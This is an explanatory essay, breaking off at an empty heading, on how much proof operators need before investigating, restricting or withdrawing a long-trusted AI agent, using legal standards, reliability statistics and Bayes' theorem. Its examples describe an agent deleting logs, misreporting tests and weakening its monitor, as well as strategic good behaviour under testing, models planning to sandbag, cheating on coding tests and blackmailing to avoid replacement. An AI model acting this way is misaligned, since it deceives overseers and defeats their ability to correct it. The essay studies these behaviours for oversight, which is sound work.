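# Standards of proof for acting against an AI system with a long record of good behaviour

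## What is being decided when a trusted AI system comes under suspicion?

A standard of proof is a rule about how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. The law uses several standards. A police officer needs only a reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street, while a criminal jury must have no reasonable doubt before it convicts. People who run artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem, which is hardest when a system has worked well for a long time and then does several odd things, none of which proves anything alone. They have to judge how much the good record counts in the system's favour, how much the odd events together count against it, and how sure they need to be before they investigate, restrict or withdraw the system.

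Consider a fictional example. A company uses an AI agent, a program that relies on a language model to carry out tasks by itself, to manage its software. Over 18 months the agent completes 200,000 tasks without a known violation of its instructions. Then, within six weeks, staff notice four anomalies, meaning acts that depart from what they expected or instructed and whose cause they do not yet know:

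- A log file, which should list the agent's actions during one job, is missing.
- The agent opened a folder outside its assignment.
- It reported the result of a test that it never ran.
- It changed a setting in the software that monitors its work, and later described the change as a fix.

Each of these events could have an innocent explanation. A routine clean-up may have deleted the log. The agent may have opened the folder while looking for a file it needed. Language models sometimes report work they have not done, without any plan to deceive. The old monitoring setting may have been producing useless alerts. Forgetting is a more general possible explanation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent can stray from an assignment because it has forgotten it.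 But the four events could also be the connected acts of an agent that looks where it should not, removes the traces, misreports what it did and weakens the monitoring.

### The act, the disposition and the measure

Deciding what to do about the agent involves three questions: whether it committed a given act deliberately, whether it has a bad disposition, and which measure the company should take. People easily confuse them because the same four anomalies are relevant to all three.

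A question about an act has two parts: whether the agent did it, and whether it did so deliberately. Criminal law makes the same distinction. Ross (2024) explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that to prove theft, a prosecutor must show both that the accused took the property and that he intended to take it. The company's anomalies differ in which part is uncertain. Access records show that the agent opened the folder, so only its purpose is in doubt. Nobody knows whether the agent deleted the log. The false test report exists, and any dispute is over whether it was an error or a deception. What "deliberately" means for a program is contested. A workable reading is that the agent deleted the log deliberately if its processing was directed at getting rid of the record, and not if the record vanished as a side effect of, say, freeing disk space.

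A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and one can have grounds to suspect it without being sure of any single act. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, observe that courts, for good reasons, judge acts rather than people, whereas an employer usually wants to know how somebody will behave in future. Their opening case concerns a Vermont police officer accused of harassing a department employee over several months. The court did not let four other witnesses testify about similar treatment, and the jury acquitted him. The department, which had suspended him when prosecutors brought the charges, reinstated him at once. It thereby adopted the criminal trial's very high standard of proof and its exclusion of the other four accounts, though it had no obvious need for either. The jury had to decide whether the officer had harassed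 one woman, but the department had to decide whether to keep employing a man who might make a habit of it, and the other four accounts bore directly on that.

The answers can even be opposite. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the analogy of a person with heart disease who has several chest pains, none of them caused by the heart. Similarly, an employee could be a harasser even though every specific accusation against him is false. The agent could be disposed to evade oversight even if a clean-up script deleted the log and the other anomalies have similarly innocent causes. Or it could have deliberately weakened the monitoring once, in response to a badly worded request, without having any lasting tendency to evade oversight. If the company finds innocent causes for all four anomalies, it has lost its evidence for suspicion, but it has not shown that the agent is trustworthy.

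Dispositions are also harder to prove than acts. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. Addington disputed the conclusion that he was probably dangerous, but not the threats and assaults that the state's witnesses described. The Court said that the basic issue in a criminal trial is whether the accused committed the act, whereas in a commitment hearing experts must also interpret the facts. It doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and it required an intermediate standard instead. It also pointed out that everyone behaves abnormally sometimes, and that a factfinder might commit a person because of "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". The same caution applies to an agent that has completed 200,000 tasks, because it will probably have done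 some odd things whatever its disposition.

### The range of measures

How to respond to a suspected AI system is a practical decision that depends on the consequences of each option as well as the facts. The options range from closer monitoring, which has few drawbacks, to irreversible steps.

| Measure | What it involves | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Staff or a second program check more of the agent's actions | Yes |
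| Investigation | Staff reconstruct the odd events from other records and repeat the tasks under observation | Yes, apart from the time spent |
| Restriction | The agent loses permissions or needs approval for certain actions | Yes |
| Suspension | The agent stops work for a time | Yes, apart from the work lost |
| Retraining | The developer alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Only if the developer kept the old weights |
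| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model from use | Yes, as long as the weights exist |
| Deletion | The developer destroys every copy of the weights | No |
| Public finding of misalignment | A developer or authority announces that the model tends to pursue aims its makers did not intend | Only in part: a retraction may not repair the reputation |

An interim measure is a reversible restriction that lasts only while people establish the facts. It can come before any finding about acts or dispositions. The company can close the folder to the agent this afternoon, before anyone decides why the agent went there, and reopen it next week. The Vermont department's original suspension of its officer worked this way. Developers combine such measures and reverse them. For example, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after unwanted behaviour, trained it further, added monitoring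 of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

The company in the example can take the milder steps by itself. Only whoever controls the weights, normally the developer, can retrain, retire or delete the model, and each of these affects every other customer who uses it. Retraining also changes the weights that produced the 18 months of good work, and it is not obvious how much of that record applies to the new ones.

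Retiring an AI model can be reversible, whereas dismissing a human employee, as Schauer and Zeckhauser note, ordinarily precludes rehiring. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, so that it could make them available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, which left service on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models is the cost of serving them, which grows roughly in line with their number, so a retirement need not imply any accusation. Deleting a model, by contrast, makes a mistaken decision impossible to correct and destroys what investigators would want to examine.

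A public finding affects more than the decision that prompted it. If a school quietly declines to hire a teacher, he can still find work elsewhere, but a public announcement that he harassed students will also affect how others treat him. Schauer and Zeckhauser conclude that, because of this stigma, one needs more confidence to make a public finding. For an AI model, the equivalent harm would fall largely on its developer and on other users, who may abandon a sound product. The company can avoid that risk for now, because it can restrict its own agent without publishing a verdict on the model.

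### The legal standards of proof

Lawyers have names for different degrees of certainty, and four of them are enough for most purposes. Reasonable suspicion permits a brief police stop. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, but the suspicion may well be wrong. American courts developed this standard after *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), as *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) recounts, to allow a limited search on weaker grounds than an arrest requires. The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence, governs most civil disputes and requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. American courts use clear and convincing evidence, the intermediate standard of the *Addington* case, before ending a parent's rights over a child as well. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ross stresses that a court must acquit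 if a reasonable doubt remains, even if it sees a good chance that the accused is guilty.

For their analysis, Schauer and Zeckhauser assign numbers to three of these standards: .51 for the balance of probabilities, roughly .75 for clear and convincing evidence, and roughly .95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They call .75 the roughest of the three and acknowledge that some scholars reject putting numbers on the standards at all. They give no figure for reasonable suspicion.

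Courts do not adopt a figure for reasonable doubt. When a trial judge told jurors that it meant something above fifty per cent, the Massachusetts Appeals Court, in *Commonwealth v. Sullivan* (1985), objected that the idea is "not susceptible to quantification". A Nevada court warned in *McCullough v. State* that putting a number on it may lower the prosecution's burden. Judges do name a number when researchers ask, however, and their average was about 90 per cent in two surveys that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reviews, one from around 1970 and one from 1982. In the older survey, about a third of the judges answered 100 per cent, a third 90 or 95, and a third 80. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., nevertheless drew on that survey in 2004 when it overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile. The only evidence had been an eyewitness who put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten.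 A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold".

The burden of proof differs from the standard of proof, although many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The burden determines who has to prove a claim, and so who loses if nobody can prove anything, while the standard determines how strong the proof must be. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that the presumption of innocence is compatible with a much lower standard. In the case of the missing log, if no backup exists and nobody can find out what deleted the file, the burden can determine the outcome even when the evidence and the standard stay the same. The agent keeps working if the people who want to suspend it carry the burden, but it stops if its defenders must show that it is safe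 to run.

### Probabilities and the two kinds of error

The remaining terms come from probability theory, and a smoke alarm can illustrate them. Suppose a household cooks dinner at home on 1,000 evenings, and something in the kitchen catches fire on 10 of them. Before anyone hears the alarm, the probability of a fire on a given evening is 1 in 100. This is the prior probability, which is how likely a claim is before one considers a piece of evidence.

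The alarm sounds in 9 of the 10 fires. It also sounds on 99 of the 990 evenings without a fire, because of steam or burnt toast. The chance of hearing it is therefore 90 per cent if there is a fire and 10 per cent if there is none. The ratio of these two chances, 9, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The alarm sounds on 108 evenings in total, 9 of them with a fire, so the probability of a fire once it has sounded, called the posterior probability, is 9 in 108, or about 8 per cent. That is about eight times the probability before the alarm sounded, but a fire is still improbable because fires are rare.

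A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it gives no reason to favour either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. The blood at a crime scene is type A, and so is the blood of the accused. The match was certain if he is guilty, but had a probability of one half if he is innocent and half of the possible suspects have type A blood. The ratio is 2 to 1, which is weak evidence of guilt. If every suspect had type A blood, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the match would be worthless. Scholars dispute whether this arithmetic captures what courts mean by relevance, but the company can still use it to ask how much more likely each anomaly is if the agent is unsound than if it is sound. If the clean-up script deletes sound agents' logs as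 often as unsound agents' logs go missing, the missing logs are not evidence of a bad disposition.

Unlike the household, which can count its fires, the company has no count of unsound agents to give it a prior. It must estimate the prior, partly from the agent's record, and it must estimate the likelihood ratios too.

A company that suspects its AI agent is unsound can err in two ways, however likely it thinks the suspicion is to be true. A false alarm is acting against a sound system, and a miss is failing to act against an unsound one. A standard of proof, in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the parties. If the company suspends the agent on slight suspicion, it will sometimes lose a sound agent for nothing, but if it waits until it is nearly certain, it may leave an unsound one in charge of its software. Raising the standard makes false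 alarms rarer and misses more common, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both at once, the company needs better evidence, which is a reason to investigate before deciding anything else.

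## How much does a long record of good behaviour prove?

The simplest way to turn the agent's record into a number is to treat each of its 200,000 tasks as an independent trial with the same chance p of a violation. The probability of completing n tasks without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 tasks, 3/n is 1.5 in 100,000, or one violation in about 67,000 tasks. If the agent's true rate were higher, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run this long, so the company can take 1.5 in 100,000 as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. An agent at that bound would commit about three violations in its next 200,000 tasks.

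The rule assumes that the tasks are alike, but a software agent's tasks vary. Suppose that 199,000 of them were routine updates and only 1,000 gave the agent access to the monitoring software. For violations that involve the monitoring, n is 1,000 and the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is two hundred times the bound for all 200,000 tasks. The trials also aren't independent if many of them are near copies, as when an agent runs the same job every night for a year.

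### The limits of testing

Engineers who certify aircraft software recognised the limits of such records decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is about one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still expect to wait 114 years. The calculation applies to black-box testing, in which testers see only a program's inputs and outputs, and the agent's record is evidence of this kind.

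Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculated that the probability of it running for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another clean period as long as the last is therefore one half, so 18 clean months give the company even odds of another 18. Stronger predictions require stronger prior beliefs. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test begins that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

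Aviation engineers study how a system works and how it was built until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. If they are 95 per cent confident of this, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can do the same for AI. Developers train a model on examples and do not understand its inner workings well enough to justify such confidence. Without that confidence, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. They advise placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems that check it.

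The company does not need airliner-level safety for most of what its agent does. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they rejected a single numerical limit for all systems. For an error that wastes an afternoon's work, a bound of 1.5 in 100,000 may be more than enough. For an act that could ruin the company, such as deleting its software together with the backups, the company might want a bound of one in a million. That would take 3 million clean tasks, or 22.5 years at the agent's present pace.

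By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the doubt then shifts to the testing equipment and the procedure for judging whether a result is correct. The agent's record is open to the same doubt, because "without a known violation" means only that nobody noticed one. If staff closely checked one task in a hundred, chosen at random, the company has a record of only 2,000 clean tasks, and the bound rises to 1.5 in 1,000.

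### Would an unsound agent have behaved differently?

The rule of three estimates how often the agent breaks its instructions. Judging whether it has a bad disposition requires comparing how probable its record would be if it were sound with how probable the same record would be if it were unsound. The record counts in the agent's favour only to the extent that an unsound agent would have behaved differently and staff would have noticed.

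Suppose the company initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the agent was covertly disobedient, meaning disposed to break instructions and hide the fact. Of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be covertly disobedient and 950 would be sound. Assume for simplicity that staff never wrongly accuse a sound agent. If the company's checks would have exposed four in five of the disobedient agents by now, 10 of the 50 still have clean records, and the probability that an agent with a clean record is disobedient is 10 in 960, or about 1 per cent. If the checks would have exposed only one in five, 40 remain, and the probability is 40 in 990, or about 4 per cent.

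Both results come from the same 200,000 clean tasks. The number of tasks does not appear in the calculation at all, and it matters only because more tasks give staff more chances to catch a disobedient agent. Before it takes comfort from the length of the record, the company should therefore ask how good its checks were. (A court faces a similar question when a defendant offers evidence of good character.)

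Many tasks are unlikely to reveal whether an agent is sound. An unsound agent usually has nothing to gain by spoiling a routine update, so it will do the update properly, as a sound one would. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this point about today's models. It argues that a model with a deep aim of being helpful and a model with stranger aims that usually coincide with helpfulness would both be helpful in typical cases, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual ones. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on difficult programming tasks by producing the results needed to pass the tests instead of solving the problem.

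The site selects cases that support its pessimistic view, and failures in odd situations can have causes other than strange aims. But its advice to examine unusual cases is useful even to readers who reject its conclusion. The company could search its records for tasks in which an instruction stood in the way of finishing the job, or in which the agent could have obtained access it did not need. If the agent behaved well in a few hundred such tasks, that would be better evidence about the agent's disposition than all the routine updates together.

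### Strategic good behaviour

If unsound agents can take the checks into account, it is especially hard to estimate how many of them the checks would have exposed. Strategic good behaviour means behaving well because someone is watching or testing, while being disposed to act otherwise when that is to the agent's advantage.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a proposal to keep a highly intelligent AI in a closed test environment and release it only if it behaves well there. The blogger guive, in *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, quotes his objection that behaving well in the test is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. A friendly AI cooperates because it aims to, while an unfriendly one cooperates because its makers will otherwise never release it. If both are certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test is worthless as evidence.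 Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point at which the unfriendly AI ceases to cooperate, once human opposition can no longer stop it.

The argument does not depend on whether an AI has feelings or conscious plans. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. HP printers accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them months later, when an update that HP had programmed with a delay took effect. People designed both deceptions, but something similar happened without design when researchers bred digital organisms by simulated evolution. The researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly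 in those episodes and fast in all the others. Training that rewards an AI model for good behaviour under observation could conceivably have the same effect.

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, to work out when tests are informative. In their example, a developer gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant can write secure or insecure code. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that writing insecure code in real use serves its aims better than writing secure code.

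Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random in 1 per cent of cases, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a pass almost rules out misalignment. The rule of three also relies on a fixed rate.

Now suppose the assistant can always tell a test from real use. If it is misaligned, it writes secure code in every test and insecure code in real use. A sound assistant also passes every test, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50 per cent however many tests the assistant passes.

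If a misaligned assistant cannot tell tests from real use, it must write insecure code with the same probability in both. A higher probability means more insecure code if the developer deploys it, but also makes it more likely to fail a test. If the assistant gains nothing from writing secure code in real use, its best compromise is a probability of about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it will write about 10 insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to about 27 per cent, but a misaligned assistant that passes does fairly little damage.

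The formula that Kovařík and colleagues give also implies that the assistant's best policy is never to write insecure code if it cannot tell tests from real use and gains even a thousandth as much from writing secure code in real use as from writing insecure code. It then passes every test, so the results give no information about its disposition, and it is harmless until something reveals whether it is being tested or used.

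A system may only occasionally come across clues about whether it is being tested, and whether extra tests can expose a misaligned system depends on where those clues occur. If real use often contains something no test contains, such as live payment records, an assistant that sees no such records can infer that it is probably in a test. A misaligned assistant can then behave well until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use, in which case extra tests will not catch it. If tests often contain signs that they are tests and real use rarely contains any, the absence of such signs suggests real use. A misaligned assistant may then misbehave when it sees none, and a sufficiently realistic test can catch it.

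All of this assumes that the developer recognises insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in ways the developer cannot detect. If it is misaligned, it never truly complies, and a clean record shows only that it has avoided detectable harm. They add that a deceptive system might favour misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. Each of the agent's four anomalies fits that description, but each could also be an honest mistake.

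The agent earned its record in real use, which counts in its favour because an agent disposed to behave well in tests and badly at work would have had 200,000 occasions to misbehave. But an agent might wait for a better opportunity than ordinary work provides. For such an agent, all monitored work is a test, and "real use" begins when nobody is checking or when it has enough access to succeed. Kovařík and colleagues present their models as basic illustrations and warn against applying the results to reality without checking the assumptions, so the company should not borrow their percentages. The models do show that the value of a clean record depends heavily on what the agent can find out about its situation.

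Researchers call this ability situational awareness, and they call the part that concerns recognising tests evaluation awareness. In mid-2025, Kovařík and colleagues described existing models' scores on situational awareness benchmarks as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and expected them to improve steadily. They also reproduce the recorded reasoning of Claude 3.7 during a biology test. The model had read in documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that the real test might be whether it would do so, and submitted the correct ones. Its honest result therefore depended partly on suspecting that it was being observed.

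Such results from mid-2025 cannot supply a figure for a model in use in late 2026. The company using it would have to measure its own agent, for example by mixing artificial tasks with real ones and comparing the agent's behaviour and recorded reasoning on the two kinds of task. A difference would be more informative than the absence of any remark about testing, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

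### Can anything count in the agent's favour?

If good behaviour may be strategic, it can seem that no amount of it would count as evidence that an AI is safe. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by Danaher, examines this worry by comparing Bostrom's reasoning with an argument about God. Sceptical theists believe in God and face the objection that some suffering seems to serve no purpose. They reply that humans know too little to infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is safe just because it seems safe. Critics object that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. They argue that a sceptical theist who found a dying child tied to a tree could not know whether to help, because the child's suffering might be necessary for some greater good.

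Danaher describes two opposite conclusions one could draw about AI. One is that the idea of a treacherous turn leads to absurdity and needs revising. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have been hiding both and waiting to act. Engineers would also have to stop relying on past performance to predict future performance, though this has served them well. David Hume argued that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet everyone rightly plans for tomorrow. The other conclusion is that Bostrom's fear is justified and he does not take it far enough. If good behaviour cannot reassure anyone, people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher endorses neither. He thinks the debate must first settle how seriously to take scenarios that are merely possible.

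Probability theory allows a less extreme position than either. A good record counts for less if the agent may be behaving strategically, but it can still count for something, as the difference between 1 and 4 per cent shows. guive makes a related point about research into the internal workings of models. If finding thoughts of a takeover inside a model would be evidence that it is scheming, then looking for them and finding none must be at least weak evidence that it is not. Likewise, if catching the agent in a violation would raise the company's suspicion, 18 months of checks that found none must lower that suspicion somewhat.

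A clean record does not count against the agent, even if it proves nothing. If no covertly disobedient agent would ever have been caught, the probability that this one is disobedient stays at the company's initial 5 per cent, and raising it requires other evidence. The anomalies might provide some, but it is odd to assume that the agent is too careful ever to be noticed and also to treat a missing log as a slip that gave it away. The more careless a disobedient agent is assumed to be, the more the 18 clean months count in this agent's favour.

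The weight Bostrom's argument deserves also depends on what the system can do. Danaher notes that the argument concerns an AI able to keep up a longer and deeper deception than any typical human. OpenAI found that some of its models forget their instructions during long tasks, and an agent like that is unlikely to carry out an 18-month plan. This is only partly reassuring, because the digital organisms had a standing tendency to react differently to two kinds of situation without having any plan.

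A related charge is that the suspicion is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could refute it. guive considers this charge against the theory that some AI systems will be schemers. guive uses "schemer" to mean a system that understands and manipulates its own training so that it can later gain power and pursue long-term goals its developers did not intend. A schemer and a sound model would both have good reason to say no if asked whether they were scheming. An attempted takeover would confirm the theory, but too late for the evidence to be useful.

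guive, who came across the idea in a short online post by Matthew Barnett, discusses a test that removes the reason for waiting. Experimenters train a model, tell it that they will soon delete its weights, and really intend to do so. They may also offer it a later reward if it admits to scheming and lets them study it. A schemer that goes on behaving well will lose its chance to pursue its goals, so it should try to escape or negotiate before the deadline. A model without such goals has no comparable reason to resist.

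guive estimates a 10 per cent chance that the next big increase in the scale of language models will produce schemers. The estimated chance of an escape attempt is 55 per cent for a schemer and 5 per cent for any other model, so a clear attempt would raise the probability of scheming from 10 to about 55 per cent. Quiet acceptance is weaker evidence. guive expects it from 30 per cent of schemers and 90 per cent of other models, which would raise the probability that the model is not scheming from 90 to about 96 per cent.

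These figures depend on how a schemer would reason, and guive considers several ways the prediction could fail. The model might not believe the threat, though the experimenters could make it credible by signing a contract to pay a third party, say, 10 billion dollars if they spare a model that accepts deletion. A schemer might also accept deletion so that developers conclude its type is safe and build more models with similar goals. That makes sense only if it expects later models to share its goals and does not mind which model achieves them. Or it might hope that future AIs would reward its sacrifice, although guive points out that future humans might equally want to reward a confession.

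The most serious objection to the test is that a harmless model might imitate the rebellious computers of science fiction. guive mentions an earlier study in which researchers gave a model a prompt much like the deletion threat and found that one of the training texts that most influenced its answer was a dialogue with HAL, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. guive suggests discounting an escape attempt if such texts explain it, and thinks that modern training has made such imitation rare. The evidence for this is mixed. In informal trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a pretended deletion. But Kovařík and colleagues report that, according to its system card, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of cases when it believed that another model was about to replace it. Blackmail is not an escape attempt, and its cause is open to dispute. Still, if 30 per cent of models that are not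 scheming would resist deletion, instead of guive's 5 per cent, an escape attempt would raise the probability of scheming only from 10 to 17 per cent.

The test is also expensive because it uses up a trained model, though guive proposes that developers share the cost. guive accepts that the test might wrong the model if such systems deserve moral consideration. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, so it would have to use an unreleased one. A company that rents an agent couldn't run the test itself, because it has no weights to delete.

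Such a company can improve its checks by using decoys. Antivirus firms set up decoy computers, called honeypots, to attract malicious programs, and Kovařík and colleagues describe an arms race in which viruses are designed to recognise the decoys. The company could give its agent tasks in which a forbidden folder is open and the monitoring appears to be off, while staff secretly keep watching. If these decoys would expose four in five disobedient agents instead of one in five, and the agent passes, the company can justify a figure of about 1 per cent instead of 4. This works only as long as the agent cannot tell the decoys from its ordinary work.

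### When a record lapses

A record is evidence about a particular system under particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from results in another. Changing the program adds a further difficulty, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They saw no way to become confident that it had not, other than running the program for a long time again.

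A new model version is the clearest case. Suppose the agent's supplier replaced the underlying model after 15 months but kept the product's name. Only the last three months of the record, or about 33,000 tasks, come from the current model, though staff may feel that they are dealing with the same trusted agent. For those tasks, the rule of three gives a bound of 9 in 100,000, six times the original figure.

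The earlier tasks still provide some evidence about how well the supplier builds its models. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which, if all n earlier products of a method succeeded and one began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four sound versions, the probability that the fifth is sound is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. They suspect even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

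When an agent is given new tools or tasks, its old record still stands but doesn't cover them. If the company allows the agent to make payments, the agent has no record of making them properly, however many updates it has installed. An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone updating it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that predictions from past operation must also allow for exposure to attackers and the gradual accumulation of stored data. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next may behave differently in its eighteenth month than in its first.

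When the stakes rise, how much a good record still proves depends on what one suspects. Certain inputs trigger an ordinary programming fault whether a mistake would cost ten dollars or ten million, so the record remains good evidence about such faults if the inputs stay the same. But an agent that behaves well for strategic reasons may be waiting for higher stakes. Eighteen months of faultless work on test servers, where misconduct would have gained the agent little, are weak evidence of what it would do with the only copy of the company's customer database.

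## How do several weak signs add up?

After 18 clean months, the company puts the probability that its agent is covertly disobedient at about 1 per cent if the checks were good, or about 4 per cent if they were poor. It then finds the four anomalies, none of which would worry it much alone, though together they may. A simple rule from probability theory is to combine such signs by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

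### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

The rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of 1 in 5.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one has seen the evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

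It also gives the probability that H is false:

P(not-H given E) = P(not-H) × P(E given not-H) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. What remains is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the smoke alarm example, the prior odds of a fire were 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio was 9. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, which is a probability of 9 in 108, as before.

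When another sign appears, the posterior odds from the first sign become the prior odds for the next. The new likelihood ratio has to allow for what has already happened. It compares how probable the new sign is in a disobedient agent that has shown the first sign with how probable it is in a sound agent that has shown it. This complication disappears if the signs are independent given each hypothesis. That means that among disobedient agents, those that have lost a log are no more likely than the rest to open a wrong folder, and that the same is true among sound agents. The rule for n signs is then:

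posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Here L₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first sign, and so on. The signs can still be correlated in a group that includes both obedient and disobedient agents. An agent that has lost a log is more likely to be disobedient, and therefore more likely to open a wrong folder. But multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence against an agent if the signs share an innocent cause, or if staff noticed only the events that looked suspicious.

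### Repeated accusations

Schauer and Zeckhauser apply this reasoning to a teacher accused of harassment. Suppose a school would dismiss a teacher if there were a 35 per cent chance that he had harassed someone. It receives a charge it considers 10 per cent likely to be true, which is not enough. Two more charges of the same strength follow. If the charges are unrelated, and no teacher is more prone to harassment than any other, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. With seven such charges it would be 52 per cent.

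Schauer and Zeckhauser call this a very crude example, because some people are more likely to harass than others. Suppose instead that 1 teacher in 100 is a harasser, and that a harasser is 11 times as likely as an innocent teacher to attract a charge. One charge raises the odds that a teacher is a harasser from 1:99 to 11:99, which is again a probability of 10 per cent. Three charges raise the odds to 1,331:99, a probability of 93.1 per cent.

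So three charges that each give a probability of 10 per cent alone can together give either 27 or 93 per cent, depending on the calculation. In the crude calculation, a new charge leaves the earlier ones as doubtful as before, whereas in the other, each charge makes it more likely that the teacher is a harasser. The 27 per cent is the probability that he committed at least one of three particular acts, while the 93 per cent is the probability that he has a lasting tendency to harass.

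Their main calculation starts from a prior of .02 and assumes that a guilty person is ten times as likely as an innocent one to be accused in a given period. After one accusation the probability of guilt is:

.02 × 10 ÷ (.02 × 10 + .98) = .17

After three periods with an accusation in each, the 10 becomes 10³:

.02 × 1,000 ÷ (.02 × 1,000 + .98) = .95

The third accusation is no stronger than the first, but it has more effect on the outcome because the person is already under serious suspicion. After two accusations, the probability of guilt is about .67.

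A common mistake is to judge every new accusation against the original prior. Schauer and Zeckhauser discuss a newspaper whose editors heard eight women accuse a senator of harassment. If the editors began with a prior of .01 and each accusation was ten times as likely to be made if true as if false, the first would raise the probability to about .1 and the second to about .5. Editors who went back to .01 each time would dismiss all eight accusations as improbable.

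So far every period has contained an accusation. To allow for quiet periods, let a be the probability that a guilty person attracts an accusation in any one period, and b the same probability for an innocent person. If somebody attracts accusations in m periods out of n, the probability of guilt is:

p(m, n) = p·aᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ ÷ [p·aᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ + (1 − p)·bᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ]

Here p is the prior. The article's version has the guilty person's rate in both terms of the denominator. This must be a misprint, because the answer would then equal the prior however many accusations there were.

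The ratio of a to b is enough only when there are no quiet periods; otherwise, as Schauer and Zeckhauser note, one needs the actual rates. Suppose a person is accused in three of ten periods, with the prior still at .02 and the ratio still at 10. The three accusations alone would put the probability of guilt at 95 per cent. If innocent people attract an accusation in 1 per cent of periods and guilty people in 10 per cent, the seven quiet periods are weak evidence of innocence and lower the probability only to 91 per cent. If the rates are 5 and 50 per cent, a guilty person would rarely have so many quiet periods, and the probability falls to 19 per cent.

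### The four anomalies together

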